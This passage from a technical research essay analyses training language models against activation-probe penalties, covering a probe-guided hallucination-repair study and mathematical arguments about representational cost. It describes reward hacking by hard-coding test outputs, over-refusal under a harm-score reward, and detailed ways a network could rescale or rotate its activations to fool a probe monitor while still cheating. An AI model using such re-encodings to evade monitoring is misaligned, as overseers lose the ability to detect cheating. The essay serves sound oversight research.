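The frozen base model read the text and judged its legibility and relevance, and the reward was the probe's score multiplied by these judgements. An illegible or badly formatted continuation received −0.2, and a vague one received 0. Otherwise, a correction received its estimated probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction received 0.65 times the estimate, because retractions are easier and less useful. Training ran for 360 steps with a small KL penalty.

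Suppose the probes give the best available correction a 0.5 chance of success and the best retraction 0.9. The reward is 0.5 for correcting and 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 for retracting, so retracting is optimal. But the researchers wanted about 40% retractions, so before multiplying by 0.65 they subtracted a penalty from the retraction's score, which grew whenever the model retracted more often than that. Once the penalty reached 0.2, the reward for retracting would be 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, and correcting would be optimal. The best response to the same prompt could therefore change during the run, even though the network supplying the activations was frozen.

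The results show a change of this kind. After 60 steps, the model correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the detector had caught, and it fixed fewer than 3%. By step 96, correct retractions had fallen to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%.

The model received no reward for maintaining a flagged claim, so it had no incentive to do so even when the claim was true. Before training, Gemma maintained between 29% and 43% of the true claims that the detector had wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none. Optimizing the reward therefore produced behavior the designers would not have chosen, though the harm was limited because an answer of around 63 claims contained only about one such claim.

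### Where the 58% comes from

In the main result, the complete system reduced false claims by 58%. This reduction includes the effects of both training and the probing harness, which uses probes to flag claims and inserts Gemma's corrections and retractions into its answer as it writes. The system also used best-of-32 sampling. Gemma wrote 32 continuations for each flagged claim, and the system selected the most common action among them. The harness then inserted the continuation with the highest probe score for that action.

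The published figures, averaged over three training runs, give the following breakdown:

| | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma on its own | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained Gemma with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

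Only the 10-point improvement comes from the trained model without help. The reward scored corrections and retractions but not ordinary answers, so this improvement is a side effect of training on a different task. The model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by claiming less.

The 35 points come from errors that Gemma avoids in the rest of an answer after a correction or retraction. The last 13 come from about 3.1 successful repairs per answer, minus 0.9 true claims that the model wrongly withdrew or changed.

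Much of the effect doesn't require training. Prasad and colleagues note that inserting repairs also reduces later errors by about a quarter in the untrained model. Applying their formula for the overall reduction to their published data gives about 31% for untrained Gemma in the same harness with one sample per claim, and about 57% for the trained model. So the harness with an untrained model accounts for roughly 31 points of the 58-point reduction, training adds about 25, and best-of-32 sampling adds between 1 and 2.

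Those 25 points are still a substantial effect. With a single sample, the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. One run of supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate examples) on the reward probes' training data gave an overall reduction of 39% with the harness and essentially none in the model's ordinary writing.

### Do the probes still work on the trained model?

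Running the frozen copy alongside the trained model doubles the number of parameters to store, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes could run on the trained model's own activations instead. They used each model's activations to select the best of 32 continuations. The continuations selected with the trained model's activations fixed 22.9% of the correctly flagged claims and properly retracted 32.4%, compared with 22.7% and 32.7% with the frozen copy's. At its original cutoff of 0.7, the detector caught about 61% of false claims when run on the trained model, compared with 62% before training.

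The experiment doesn't compare how easily a model can change its behaviour and its representations, although Prasad and colleagues interpret this result as evidence that changing behaviour is far easier. Because the activations came from a frozen copy, the model could not increase its reward by changing its own representations, so training did not favour such changes, however easy they might have been. The result does suggest that 360 steps of training on the text caused little incidental damage to the probes.

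The test may also have been too easy. On ordinary answers, the KL divergence between the trained and original models' next-token probabilities averaged less than 0.02 per token, so the two models wrote very similarly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly excludes its preliminary results on reinforcement-learning checkpoints because the checkpoints' activations were almost identical to the base models', too close to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

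To select the best continuation, a probe only needs to rank the continuations correctly, and it can still do this after its original cutoff stops working. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a problem contains enough information to derive its answer, where a positive score means it does. In ten reinforcement-learning runs, a probe fitted to the base model still ranked the trained models' activations well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect ranking). But the average score on problems with too little information was between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the original cutoff of 0.

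### What longer training does to the text

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might eventually teach the model to satisfy the probe without improving its behaviour. They also note that their evaluation used the same Gemini prompts and tools that produced the probes' labels, so it could share the labels' errors, although they checked more than 500 examples by hand. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. In one, Gemma correctly fixed a detail of a US Supreme Court case, then wrote that it had never heard of the case and kept retracting its statements about it.

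Fel and colleagues trained for longer, using a harmfulness score read from a frozen copy as the entire reward, apart from a KL penalty. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a checkpoint from the first 50 updates reduced harmfulness on a standard test from 0.70 to 0.01 and answered 80% of safe prompts. After 400 updates, harmfulness was still 0.01, but the model answered only 40% of safe prompts. Its replies to harmful requests had become long moralising passages or strings of refusals that ran to the 256-token limit. A Llama model answered 58% of safe prompts after 1,000 updates. Each figure comes from a single run. The score was accurate about harm, since the replies were harmless, but it did not reward usefulness.

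## What changes when the score reads the network being trained?

When the score reads the network being trained, the objective ranks weight settings instead of policies, so two settings that produce the same policy can rank far apart.

Suppose two networks always write the honest program from the earlier example, which earns a task reward of 0.9. The probe score is 0.1 in one network and 0.7 in the other, so at λ = 0.5 their total rewards are 0.85 and 0.55. A third network always cheats, with a task reward of 1.0 and a probe score of 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Whether honesty earns more than cheating therefore depends on which honest network we compare with the cheating one.

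### The cheapest way to carry out a policy

We can still rank policies if we judge each one by its best network. For a policy π, take all the weights θ that produce it and find their lowest average score:

R(π) = inf { E[c(h_θ)] : π_θ = π }

This is the representational cost of π. Here, inf (infimum) means the lowest score or, if there is none, the limit the scores can approach from above. The average covers only responses the policy writes, so activations on other text don't count.

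Maximising over weights now splits into two steps. All the weights that produce π earn the same average task reward, J_r(π). Among them, J_r(π) − λE[c] is highest where the score is lowest, so the best they can do is J_r(π) − λR(π). The best value overall is the best of these:

sup_θ J(θ) = sup_π [ J_r(π) − λR(π) ]

Here sup (supremum) is the counterpart of inf for highest values, and π ranges over the policies the network can produce.

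The construction comes from work on weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) uses "representational cost" for the smallest weight norm with which a network can represent a function, and *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) gives the two-step identity for that case. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) extends the definition to any non-negative cost on a model's parameters. An average activation score is a function of the weights, so this definition covers it whenever the score can't be negative.

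In the two-step form, the representational penalty depends on the policy as a whole, because the same weights have to handle every prompt. This makes it different from an ordinary reward, which lets us pick the best response to each prompt separately.

A network with one hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose two equally common prompts have the correct answers "yes" and "no", and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The log-odds of "yes" are b + vh, where b is a free constant, v is a weight between −2 and 2, and h ≥ 0 is the unit's activation and also the score. The weights into the unit can set h to any nonnegative value on each prompt.

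A policy that ignores the prompt needs no activation, so its penalty is 0 and its average reward is 0.5. To give the right answer with log-odds z on both prompts, the network needs a log-odds gap of 2z between them, which requires h = z on one prompt and h = 0 on the other. The average score is then z/2. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the objective is p − λz/2, which is highest where p(1 − p) = λ/2.

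At λ = 0.1, this gives p ≈ 0.95. The only optimal policy in this example answers wrongly about 5% of the time, even though answering correctly more often would earn more task reward. No ordinary reward has a mixture as its only optimum. At λ = 0.5 and above, the optimal policies ignore the prompt.

### Equal, unequal and unreachable costs

The programming example shows how the optimal policy depends on representational cost. Each column of the table represents a policy that always gives the same response, and λ is 0.5.

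| | Honest program | Hard-coded outputs | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score before training | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value if those scores are frozen | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Value if every policy costs 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.975 | −0.025 |
| Value if the costs are 0.05, 0.4 and 0 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Value if the costs are 0.3, 0.05 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0 |

If the lowest penalty a network can receive is the same for every policy it might implement, the penalty reduces every policy's value equally, so it preserves the task optimum and deters nothing. If the lowest penalty differs between policies, the optimum shifts towards policies that networks can implement with a low penalty. This helps the designers only if every network that cheats must receive a fairly high penalty. If the lowest penalty is higher for honest policies than for cheating ones, the penalty favors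 cheating.

The scores before training are the same in all these cases. So even if a probe perfectly separates honest responses from cheating in the current network, we can't infer which policy is optimal. To know that, we would need the lowest score that any network could have while cheating, which we can't find by testing one network's activations.

Sometimes the score can get arbitrarily close to a policy's cost without reaching it. The two-step identity still holds then, but there may be no optimal network. Ongie and Parhi show that the best function in the second step yields optimal weights if some weights attain its cost.

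The consequences depend on whether the score has a lower limit. Suppose it can't be negative, and every policy can be implemented by networks with scores arbitrarily close to 0. A network's total value is then never more than its task reward. No network reaches the supremum, but any network within 0.01 of it has a task reward within 0.01 of the best possible.

The raw output of a linear probe has no lower limit. If re-encoding can reduce it indefinitely, every policy's penalty can be pushed toward minus infinity, and the objective no longer favours any of them. For example, at λ = 0.5, a network that always gives up gets a reward of 5 if its score is −10, while an honest network with a score of −2 gets 1.9.

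### Shrinking an activation

Re-encoding can produce these equal and unreachable penalties even in a single ReLU unit with activation h = max(0, wx) and output vh. The earlier example halved the weights into such units and doubled the weights out of them, but we can divide w and multiply v by any positive number k. The table starts from w = v = 2, with x = 1.

| k | w | v | Activation | Output | w² + v² | Change in output if w rises by 0.01 |
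|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | about 400 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | about 40,000 | 2 |

If the score is the size of the activation, it approaches 0 as k grows but never reaches 0 while the output is 4. The same is true of any other positive output, so the penalty on every policy built this way can be made arbitrarily small.

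A probe with a constant term approaches a different limit. Suppose the probe computes 3h − 2 and uses the logistic function to map the result to a score between 0 and 1. The score falls from 0.98 at k = 1 to 0.13 at k = 100, and approaches 0.12 as k grows further. If k is large enough, the probe gives almost the same score to everything the network reads or writes.

We can make this change to every hidden unit in a ReLU network, each with its own k, if we also divide the unit's bias by k. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, conclude that any quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the particular weights, not of the function they compute. They found that a common method of estimating a network's uncertainty gave different answers for networks with identical predictions, and they fix this by rescaling each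 network to a standard form before measuring it. The same rescaling would stop an activation penalty from rewarding this kind of shrinking, but other re-encodings would still be possible.

Many current language models use gated units instead of plain ReLUs. A gated unit multiplies a nonlinear function of its input by a second, linear function, and dividing the linear part by k has the same effect. Attention heads, which compare "query" and "key" vectors, allow still more freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes how any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries and cancelled by a matching change to the keys. For example, halving every query and doubling every key leaves the comparison unchanged.

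### Rotating a transformer's activations

Probes on language models often read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. *SliceGPT* (2024) describes how to rotate this list without changing the model's output. We multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation, so each layer receives the same input as before.

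Transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the stream's coordinates by their root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we have to move into the next weight matrix before rotating, as *QuaRot* (2024) notes. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that we can rewrite such a model in the RMSNorm form before rotating it.

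A rotation preserves an activation's length but can greatly change the score a probe gives it. Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate of a two-number stream, so its direction is u = (1, 0). The average activation is (4, 3) when a network cheats and (0, 5) when it is honest, so the average scores are 4 and 0. If we rotate the cheating network's stream by a quarter turn, (4, 3) becomes (−3, 4) and the average score falls to −3.

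We can also work out how far rotation can lower the score. Reading a rotated activation with u gives u·(Qh), which equals (Qᵀu)·h, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. Rotating the network is therefore equivalent to leaving it alone and rotating the probe. The lowest average score comes from the direction exactly opposite the average activation h̄, and is

−|u| |h̄|

The lowest score under rotation is −5 for both the cheating and the honest network, although the probe had separated them by 4 points. The direction that the designers trained the probe to find does not appear in the formula. Any remaining difference in penalty would come from the length of the average activation, which need not be related to cheating.

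### What limits re-encoding in practice?

Normalisation layers rule out many re-encodings. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that with these layers, rotations of the stream still leave the output unchanged, but invertible transformations in general do not. If we shrink a single coordinate, the layer's divisor changes by a different amount for each input, so no fixed change to the later weights can undo the effect.

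Normalisation also makes it easier to shrink the whole stream. Dividing every matrix that writes to the stream by k shrinks it, but the next normalisation restores its scale, so the matrices that read from it don't need to change. (Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which matters once the stream is tiny.) A penalty on the stream's raw size is therefore easy to evade. Multiplying by k instead can push the rotated score in the last example arbitrarily far below −5. Reading the stream after normalisation, but before the learned gain, fixes its length and so prevents both.

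Weight decay penalises extreme rescaling. Suppose that for the ReLU unit above, training minimises 0.5 times the activation plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. This total penalty is 1.08 at k = 1 and reaches its minimum of about 0.65 near k = 2.35, where the activation is 0.85. An optimum now exists, but the minimum penalty differs between policies. A unit that has to output 8 instead of 4 has a total penalty of at least 1.04, so the combined penalty favours policies that need smaller outputs, whatever the designers wanted the score to measure.

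Noise in the weights is another limit. At k = 100, an error of 0.01 in w changes the output by 2, compared with 0.02 at k = 1. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. They found that representation and function can vary separately, even in networks that are robust to input noise. Networks that are robust to parameter noise have much less flexibility and must use task-specific representations. Training that favours robustness to parameter noise might therefore avoid the more extreme encodings, though the result is for much simpler networks than language models.

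Neither weight decay nor noise prevents rotation. Rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, and random noise of equal size in every weight looks the same after a rotation. Limited numerical precision doesn't prevent it either, since *QuaRot* rotates language models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers. Limited precision does stop shrinking, but only at very small values. Because a computer can represent only finitely many weight values, an optimal setting always exists, but it may lie at the limit of what the number format can represent, which no training run would reach.

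The optimiser may restrict re-encoding more than any of these limits. A full rotation requires all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream to rotate together, which *ARO* (2026) calls a coupled rotation, but training moves in small steps from one starting network. Whether those steps lead towards a re-encoding depends on how the score enters the gradient.

### Can a potential make a live term safe?

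Potential-based shaping preserved the optimal policy for any fixed potential, so giving a live term the same form might preserve it too. Let Φ_θ(s) be a potential that is computed from the current network's activations on the text so far and is zero at the end of every response. With no discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel as before, and the added rewards sum to −Φ_θ(x), where x is the prompt.

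For any one setting of the weights, this leftover is the same for every response, but different weights have different leftovers. The objective over weights is

J(θ) = E[ r(x,y) − Φ_θ(x) ]

so the term is still an activation penalty, now on the prompt. Suppose the best network that cheats earns a task reward of 1.0, with a potential of at least 0.5 on the prompt, while an honest network earns 0.9 with a potential of 0.3. The totals are 0.5 and 0.6. The optimum has moved, although the term has the potential-based form and satisfies the terminal condition. With different potentials, it could just as easily have moved from honesty to cheating.

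Without the terminal condition, Φ = −λc gave a plain penalty on the response plus a constant, λc(x), under a frozen reading. Under a live reading, λc(x) is no longer constant and rewards a high score on the prompt. If the response scores 0.8 and the prompt 0.2, the total at λ = 0.5 is −0.3. Raising the prompt's score to 0.9 raises the total to +0.05, even if the response and its score stay the same.

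Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review of dynamic shaping covers potentials that depend on the learner's internal quantities, such as its value estimates or current policy. A guarantee of policy invariance might hold in an enlarged decision process whose states include those quantities, but invariance in the original problem "does not follow and should not be claimed". Bahrpeyma adds that the enlarged process would be enormous and specific to the learner, and that it would take further work even to show that it is stationary, as standard results require.

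Designers can preserve the original optimal policies within each update by holding the potential fixed during that update and using the same version for both terms of every difference. Each update then uses an ordinary shaped reward. Bahrpeyma describes the similar practice of recomputing stored rewards under the current potential, and notes that the learner then faces a sequence of different problems rather than one stationary objective. Every problem in the sequence has the original optimal policies, so the shaping does not deter cheating that was already optimal.

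### Utilities over programs

Economists and computer scientists studied objectives that depend on how an agent computes its behaviour long before anyone put probes in a reward. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes an agent function, which specifies an action for every history of observations, from the program that implements it. A perfectly rational agent has the best possible function, but there may be no real machine that can compute it in time. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program its machine can run.

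One of their results has the same form as a penalised reward. If each second of running time lowers the value by c, the best program runs the single decision procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can use a procedure of quality 0.9 that takes 8 seconds or one of quality 0.7 that takes 2 seconds. The slower procedure is better when c is below 0.2/6, or about 0.033, and the faster one is better above that. But running time affects when the machine acts, so it is part of the agent's behaviour. Under this definition, two programs that do the same things at the same times have the same value. A live activation score can give them different values.

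*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) comes closer to the case where the score reads the network being trained. In its games, each player chooses a machine, and the player's utility depends on both the machine's action and its complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory or program size, so a player can prefer one machine to another even if both always give the same output. Halpern and Pass credit the approach to Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1986 let players choose simple automata and penalized them for each internal state.

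Their model also shows that the best machine overall may not be the best one for each input. Suppose a player sees a large odd number and can either guess whether it is prime, gaining 2 if right and losing 1,000 if wrong, or play safe for 1. The penalty for the computation needed to test the number is larger than the gain from testing it, so the best machine always plays safe. Yet for any particular prime, a machine that outputs "prime" without computing anything would earn 2. The two-prompt network above was likewise best overall but not for each prompt, because treating the prompts differently incurred a penalty.

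Even a small penalty on internal computation can change which behaviour is optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. If the game lasts a known number of rounds and there is no such penalty, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. Halpern and Pass consider the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, which requires no memory. The best reply is to do the same until the final round and then defect, but this requires memory to count the rounds. With 20 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, the final defection gains about 0.24, so any larger penalty on memory makes cooperation an equilibrium.

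Halpern and Pass point out that in such a model, we can make any strategy a machine can compute better than every alternative by penalizing the alternatives heavily enough. Similarly, a penalty on representations could make almost any policy optimal, good or bad.

Penalties can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard equilibrium is for each player to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the penalty is 2 for a machine that randomises and 1 for a machine with a fixed move. A player who randomises can always do better by switching to the best fixed reply, which scores at least as well on average before penalties and has a penalty 1 lower. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one isn't winning and would gain by switching. Halpern and Pass show that, under certain computability conditions, an equilibrium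 exists if randomising carries no penalty.

A penalty on the activations of the network being trained can have no optimum for a different reason. The network's weights vary continuously, and re-encoding can keep lowering the score without ever reaching a minimum, whereas a single player choosing from a finite list of machines always has a best choice. Networks trained against one another under such a penalty could have both problems.

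## Does training push on the activations or only on the text?

A detached penalty changes which responses the model writes. If the penalty is differentiated, training also pushes the network to produce different activations on the same response, which can lead towards a re-encoding.

### Deriving the two parts of the gradient

For a single prompt x, let c_θ(x,y) be the score that a network with weights θ produces on response y. The penalised objective is

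J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) [ r(x,y) − λc_θ(x,y) ]

The weights affect both the probability of each response and its score, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_y [ r − λc_θ ] ∇π_θ − λ Σ_y π_θ ∇c_θ

Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, both sums are averages over the responses the model writes:

∇J = E[ (r − λc_θ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] − λE[ ∇c_θ(x,y) ]

The first average is the score-function part, named after the statistical term for ∇log π_θ, which is unrelated to the probe score c. It makes responses with a high penalised reward more probable and the others less probable. The second average is the direct part, which lowers the probe score of a given response by changing its activations. The task reward has no direct part because its value for a given text doesn't depend on the weights.

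Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, proved that the gradient splits this way in any computation that mixes random sampling with differentiable functions. In practice, which part training uses depends on where programmers put the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, showed this for KL penalties, but their derivation holds for any other function. Adding the penalty to the reward as a plain number gives only the score-function part. Adding it to the loss gives only the direct part, because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the random choice of tokens. Either part alone is generally a biased estimate of the full gradient, but adding the penalty in both places gives an unbiased one if the responses come from the current policy.

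A small example shows how much the placement matters. Suppose λ = 1 and a prompt has two possible responses. Response a earns a task reward of 1.2 and response b earns 1.0. One weight, z, sets the log-odds of writing a. Another weight, e, changes only the encoding. The score of a is 0.5 at e = 0 and falls evenly to 0 at e = 1, while the score of b is always 0.1. If p is the probability of a, the objective is

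J = p(0.7 + 0.5e) + 0.9(1 − p)

Training starts at e = 0 with both responses equally likely.

| Where the penalty enters | Initial gradient for z | Initial gradient for e | Where training leads | Task reward minus penalty there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (detached) | −0.05 | 0 | b, with e = 0 | 0.9 |
| Loss only | +0.05 | +0.25 | a, with e = 1 | 1.2 |
| Both (differentiated) | −0.05 | +0.25 | a, with e = 1 | 1.2 |

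With the penalty in the reward only, a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.9, so the model learns to write b, and e does not change. With the penalty in the loss only, training favours a from the start because of its task reward, while the direct part removes the penalty. With the penalty in both, training at first favours b, but e rises meanwhile, and once e passes 0.4, a is worth more than b. If both weights learn at the same rate, the probability of a falls only from 50% to about 49% before it starts to rise.

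### When the penalty cancels out

The score-function part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The probabilities of all the responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so

E[∇log π_θ] = Σ_y π_θ ∇log π_θ = Σ_y ∇π_θ = ∇ Σ_y π_θ = ∇1 = 0

For example, suppose a model writes a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. Raising the log-odds of a changes log π at a rate of 0.2 for a and −0.8 for b. The average, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

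If we add a number b(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x, it contributes b(x) × 0 = 0 to the score-function part. Researchers call such a number a baseline and often subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. Schulman and colleagues prove that the baseline for each random choice can depend on anything the choice doesn't influence.

A detached live potential acts as a baseline of this kind. If it is zero at the end of every response, its shaping rewards add up to −Φ_θ(x), whatever the response. Likewise, the shaping rewards from any token onwards add up to −Φ_θ(s), where s is the text before that token. The choice of token can't affect s, so the score-function part of the shaping term is zero on average. If the potential is differentiated instead of detached, the direct part −E[∇Φ_θ(x)] remains and lowers the potential on the prompt.

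In the earlier example, a live potential moved the overall optimum from a cheating network to an honest one. Detached training still favours cheating, which scores 1.0 against 0.9 for honesty, because it compares responses within the current network, where the potential cancels.

The cancellation can also remove an unwanted incentive. If gradients flow through the potential Φ = −λc and the terminal condition is missing, the policy is rewarded for a high score on the prompt. If the term is detached, that reward is only a baseline, and only the plain penalty on the response affects training.

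Sometimes designers don't want the cancellation. A probe that reads only the prompt gives every response to a prompt the same score, so adding its score to the reward as a detached term has no effect on average. In the two-prompt network from the previous section, the hidden unit's activation depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so a detached penalty on the activation cancels. Training then keeps increasing the log-odds z of a correct answer, and the activation grows too, which can lower the penalised objective that the designers wrote down. At λ = 0.1, this objective peaks at about 0.80, when the network is right about 95% of the time. By z = 10 it has fallen to 0.50, the value of a network that ignores the prompt.

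A term whose expected gradient is zero can still add noise to individual updates. Shah and colleagues found that a KL term of this kind sometimes made training unstable.

### Stable and optimal policies

Detached training resembles performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment. For example, a recommender system can change its users' preferences. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) defines two kinds of solution. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy gets more reward in the environment that this policy creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy gets more reward when each is evaluated in the environment it creates itself.

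In their one-state example, the stable policy doesn't earn the highest average reward. An agent chooses action A with probability q and action B otherwise. A's reward is 0.5 − 0.2q and B's is 0.5 + 0.2q (any positive number below 0.25 could replace 0.2). B's reward is higher whenever q is above zero, so the only stable policy is always to choose B, which earns 0.5. But choosing A a quarter of the time raises B's reward to 0.55, which more than makes up for A's reward of 0.45, and the average is 0.525.

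With a live activation score, the reward depends on the weights, so two networks with the same policy can receive different rewards. We therefore define stability for weights rather than policies. Weights θ are stable if their policy is optimal for the ordinary reward r − λc_θ, with every score fixed at the value that θ gives it. They are optimal if they maximize J(θ).

In the two-response example, the values under the two extreme encodings are:

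| | Value of a | Value of b | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | b |
| e = 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | a |

Always writing b with e = 0 is stable, with a value of 0.9. Always writing a with e = 1 is also stable and is the overall optimum, with a value of 1.2. Moving from the first to the second requires changing the response and the encoding together, because changing only the response lowers the value to 0.7 and changing only the encoding leaves it at 0.9.

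An optimal setting is not always stable under detached training, which holds the scores fixed. With its scores fixed, the best two-prompt network can get a higher reward by answering correctly more often, so training moves it away from the optimum.

Each detached update treats the current scores as fixed numbers and improves the policy against them. The network then computes new scores. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeatedly finding the best policy for the current environment converges to a stable policy if the regularizer is strong enough relative to how sharply the environment responds to policy changes. They also proved convergence for small gradient steps, under further conditions. These conditions are hard to check for a language model, where a small weight change might alter a probe score sharply. If the environment responds too abruptly to policy changes, a stable policy may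 not exist.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the gradient that training must follow to reach a performatively optimal policy. It adds two terms to the usual policy gradient, one for how the policy changes the transitions and one for how it changes the rewards. When a language model writes text, the transitions are fixed, so only the reward term remains of these additions. For the penalised reward r − λc_θ, that term is −λE[∇c_θ], which is the direct part that detaching the penalty removes. In their grid-world experiment, the method that followed the full gradient reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while a method designed to find stable policies stayed near 0.

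Stopping at a stable policy short of the optimum is a failure in performative reinforcement learning, but it may be what the designers want with an activation penalty. If a is a program that hardcodes the test outputs and b is an honest one, detached training settles on b, whereas the overall optimum is to cheat under a different encoding. But if a is a good honest program that the probe wrongly flags, detached training settles on a worse program.

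### The dispute over detached probes

In 2026, contributors to the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether detaching a probe stops a model from learning to defeat it. The post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* notes that differentiating through a probe gives training a strong signal about how to break it, and lists detached probes as a separate method.

Defenders of detached probes argued that the probes put no direct pressure on the activations, because the penalty only changes the number that multiplies ∇log π, and so no part of the update favours writing the same response with different activations. Critics replied that reinforcement learning is designed to optimise things that have no usable gradient. They argued that moving a penalty from the loss into the reward only slows optimisation, and that longer training would reach the same optima. They also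 said that the activations are as much a part of the network as its outputs, and that the reassuring experiments had been too short.

The defenders are right about the gradient, and the two-response example shows that longer training does not always make up for the missing part of it. When separate weights control the policy and the encoding, detached training leaves e unchanged no matter how long it runs. The policy approaches b and the value approaches 0.9, although 1.2 is achievable. Similarly, a reward that only compares responses does not push the optimiser to rotate a transformer's residual stream.

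However, this argument concerns the direction of an update, and it doesn't guarantee that the activations stay where they were. Training also still puts pressure on the text. Critics argued that even if a very good probe missed only one response in 10,000, reinforcement learning would find those responses. A run of 500 steps with 512 responses per step samples 256,000 responses, so it would contain about 26 such misses even if training didn't make them more common. If the missed responses also earn a high task reward, each one pushes the policy towards writing more responses like it.

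But the same thing would happen with a frozen reading, where re-encoding can't affect the reward. The example therefore shows that a detached probe needs to be accurate on rare, high-reward responses, not that training will change how the network represents a given response.

Whether reinforcement learning reaches the same optima depends on the method. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) note that earlier algorithms for performative reinforcement learning, where a policy changes its own environment, aimed only at stable policies. Their algorithm reaches the optimal policy without an exact gradient, if a regularizer is strong enough relative to the environment's response. It compares the values of nearby policies, each in the environment that policy creates. Ordinary language model training compares responses from a single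 set of weights, so it lacks this information about how nearby policies differ in value.

The commenters on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* were less certain than either summary suggests. One found the detached method less concerning but accepted that it could still break the probe. Another guessed that it would be worse, because a model trained with reinforcement learning would learn to avoid triggering many probes, whereas differentiating through one probe would probably defeat only that one. This guess has some basis, since a change in the text affects every probe that reads it, while a rotation of the activations can be specific to one probe's direction. But a text may also score low on many probes because it is honest.

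According to a further comment, a reward model with a linear output layer is essentially a probe on its final residual stream, and developers have trained against such models without obvious harm to interpretability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reward model is usually a separate network with fixed weights, and so a frozen reading.

The post leaves open how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. There is some encouraging evidence from a related method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that preference training with probes kept toxicity easier for probes to detect than classifier-based training did.

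### Weights that control both text and activations

The two-response example gave the policy and the encoding separate weights, but in a language model the same weights usually affect both. Let g be the score-function part of the gradient and η the step size. A detached update changes the weights by ηg, which changes the score of a given response by approximately

η ∇c_θ · g

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular. Otherwise the score drifts, and it can rise or fall because the update isn't designed to lower it.

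Suppose that each time the log-odds z falls by 1, the encoding weight e rises by 0.1. Detached training starts at z = 0 and e = 0 and lowers z, because b is worth more. When z reaches −4, e has reached 0.4, and both responses are worth 0.9. Training stops there, with the model still writing response a about 1.8% of the time. With separate weights, this share would keep falling towards zero. If drift from another part of training pushed e above 0.4, a would be worth more than b, and detached training would favour it.

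Human motivation may avoid some of this problem. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* gives the example of compassion. A person can feel distress when they believe a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward seems to respond to activations within a learned model of the world. If only prediction errors train that model, the reward can't directly reshape the beliefs that trigger it. A language model has no such separation when reinforcement learning updates all of its weights. Training only the layers above the one the probe reads could create it, because the activations at the probe's layer would then stay the same for any given text, as they would in a frozen model.

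### Selecting among networks

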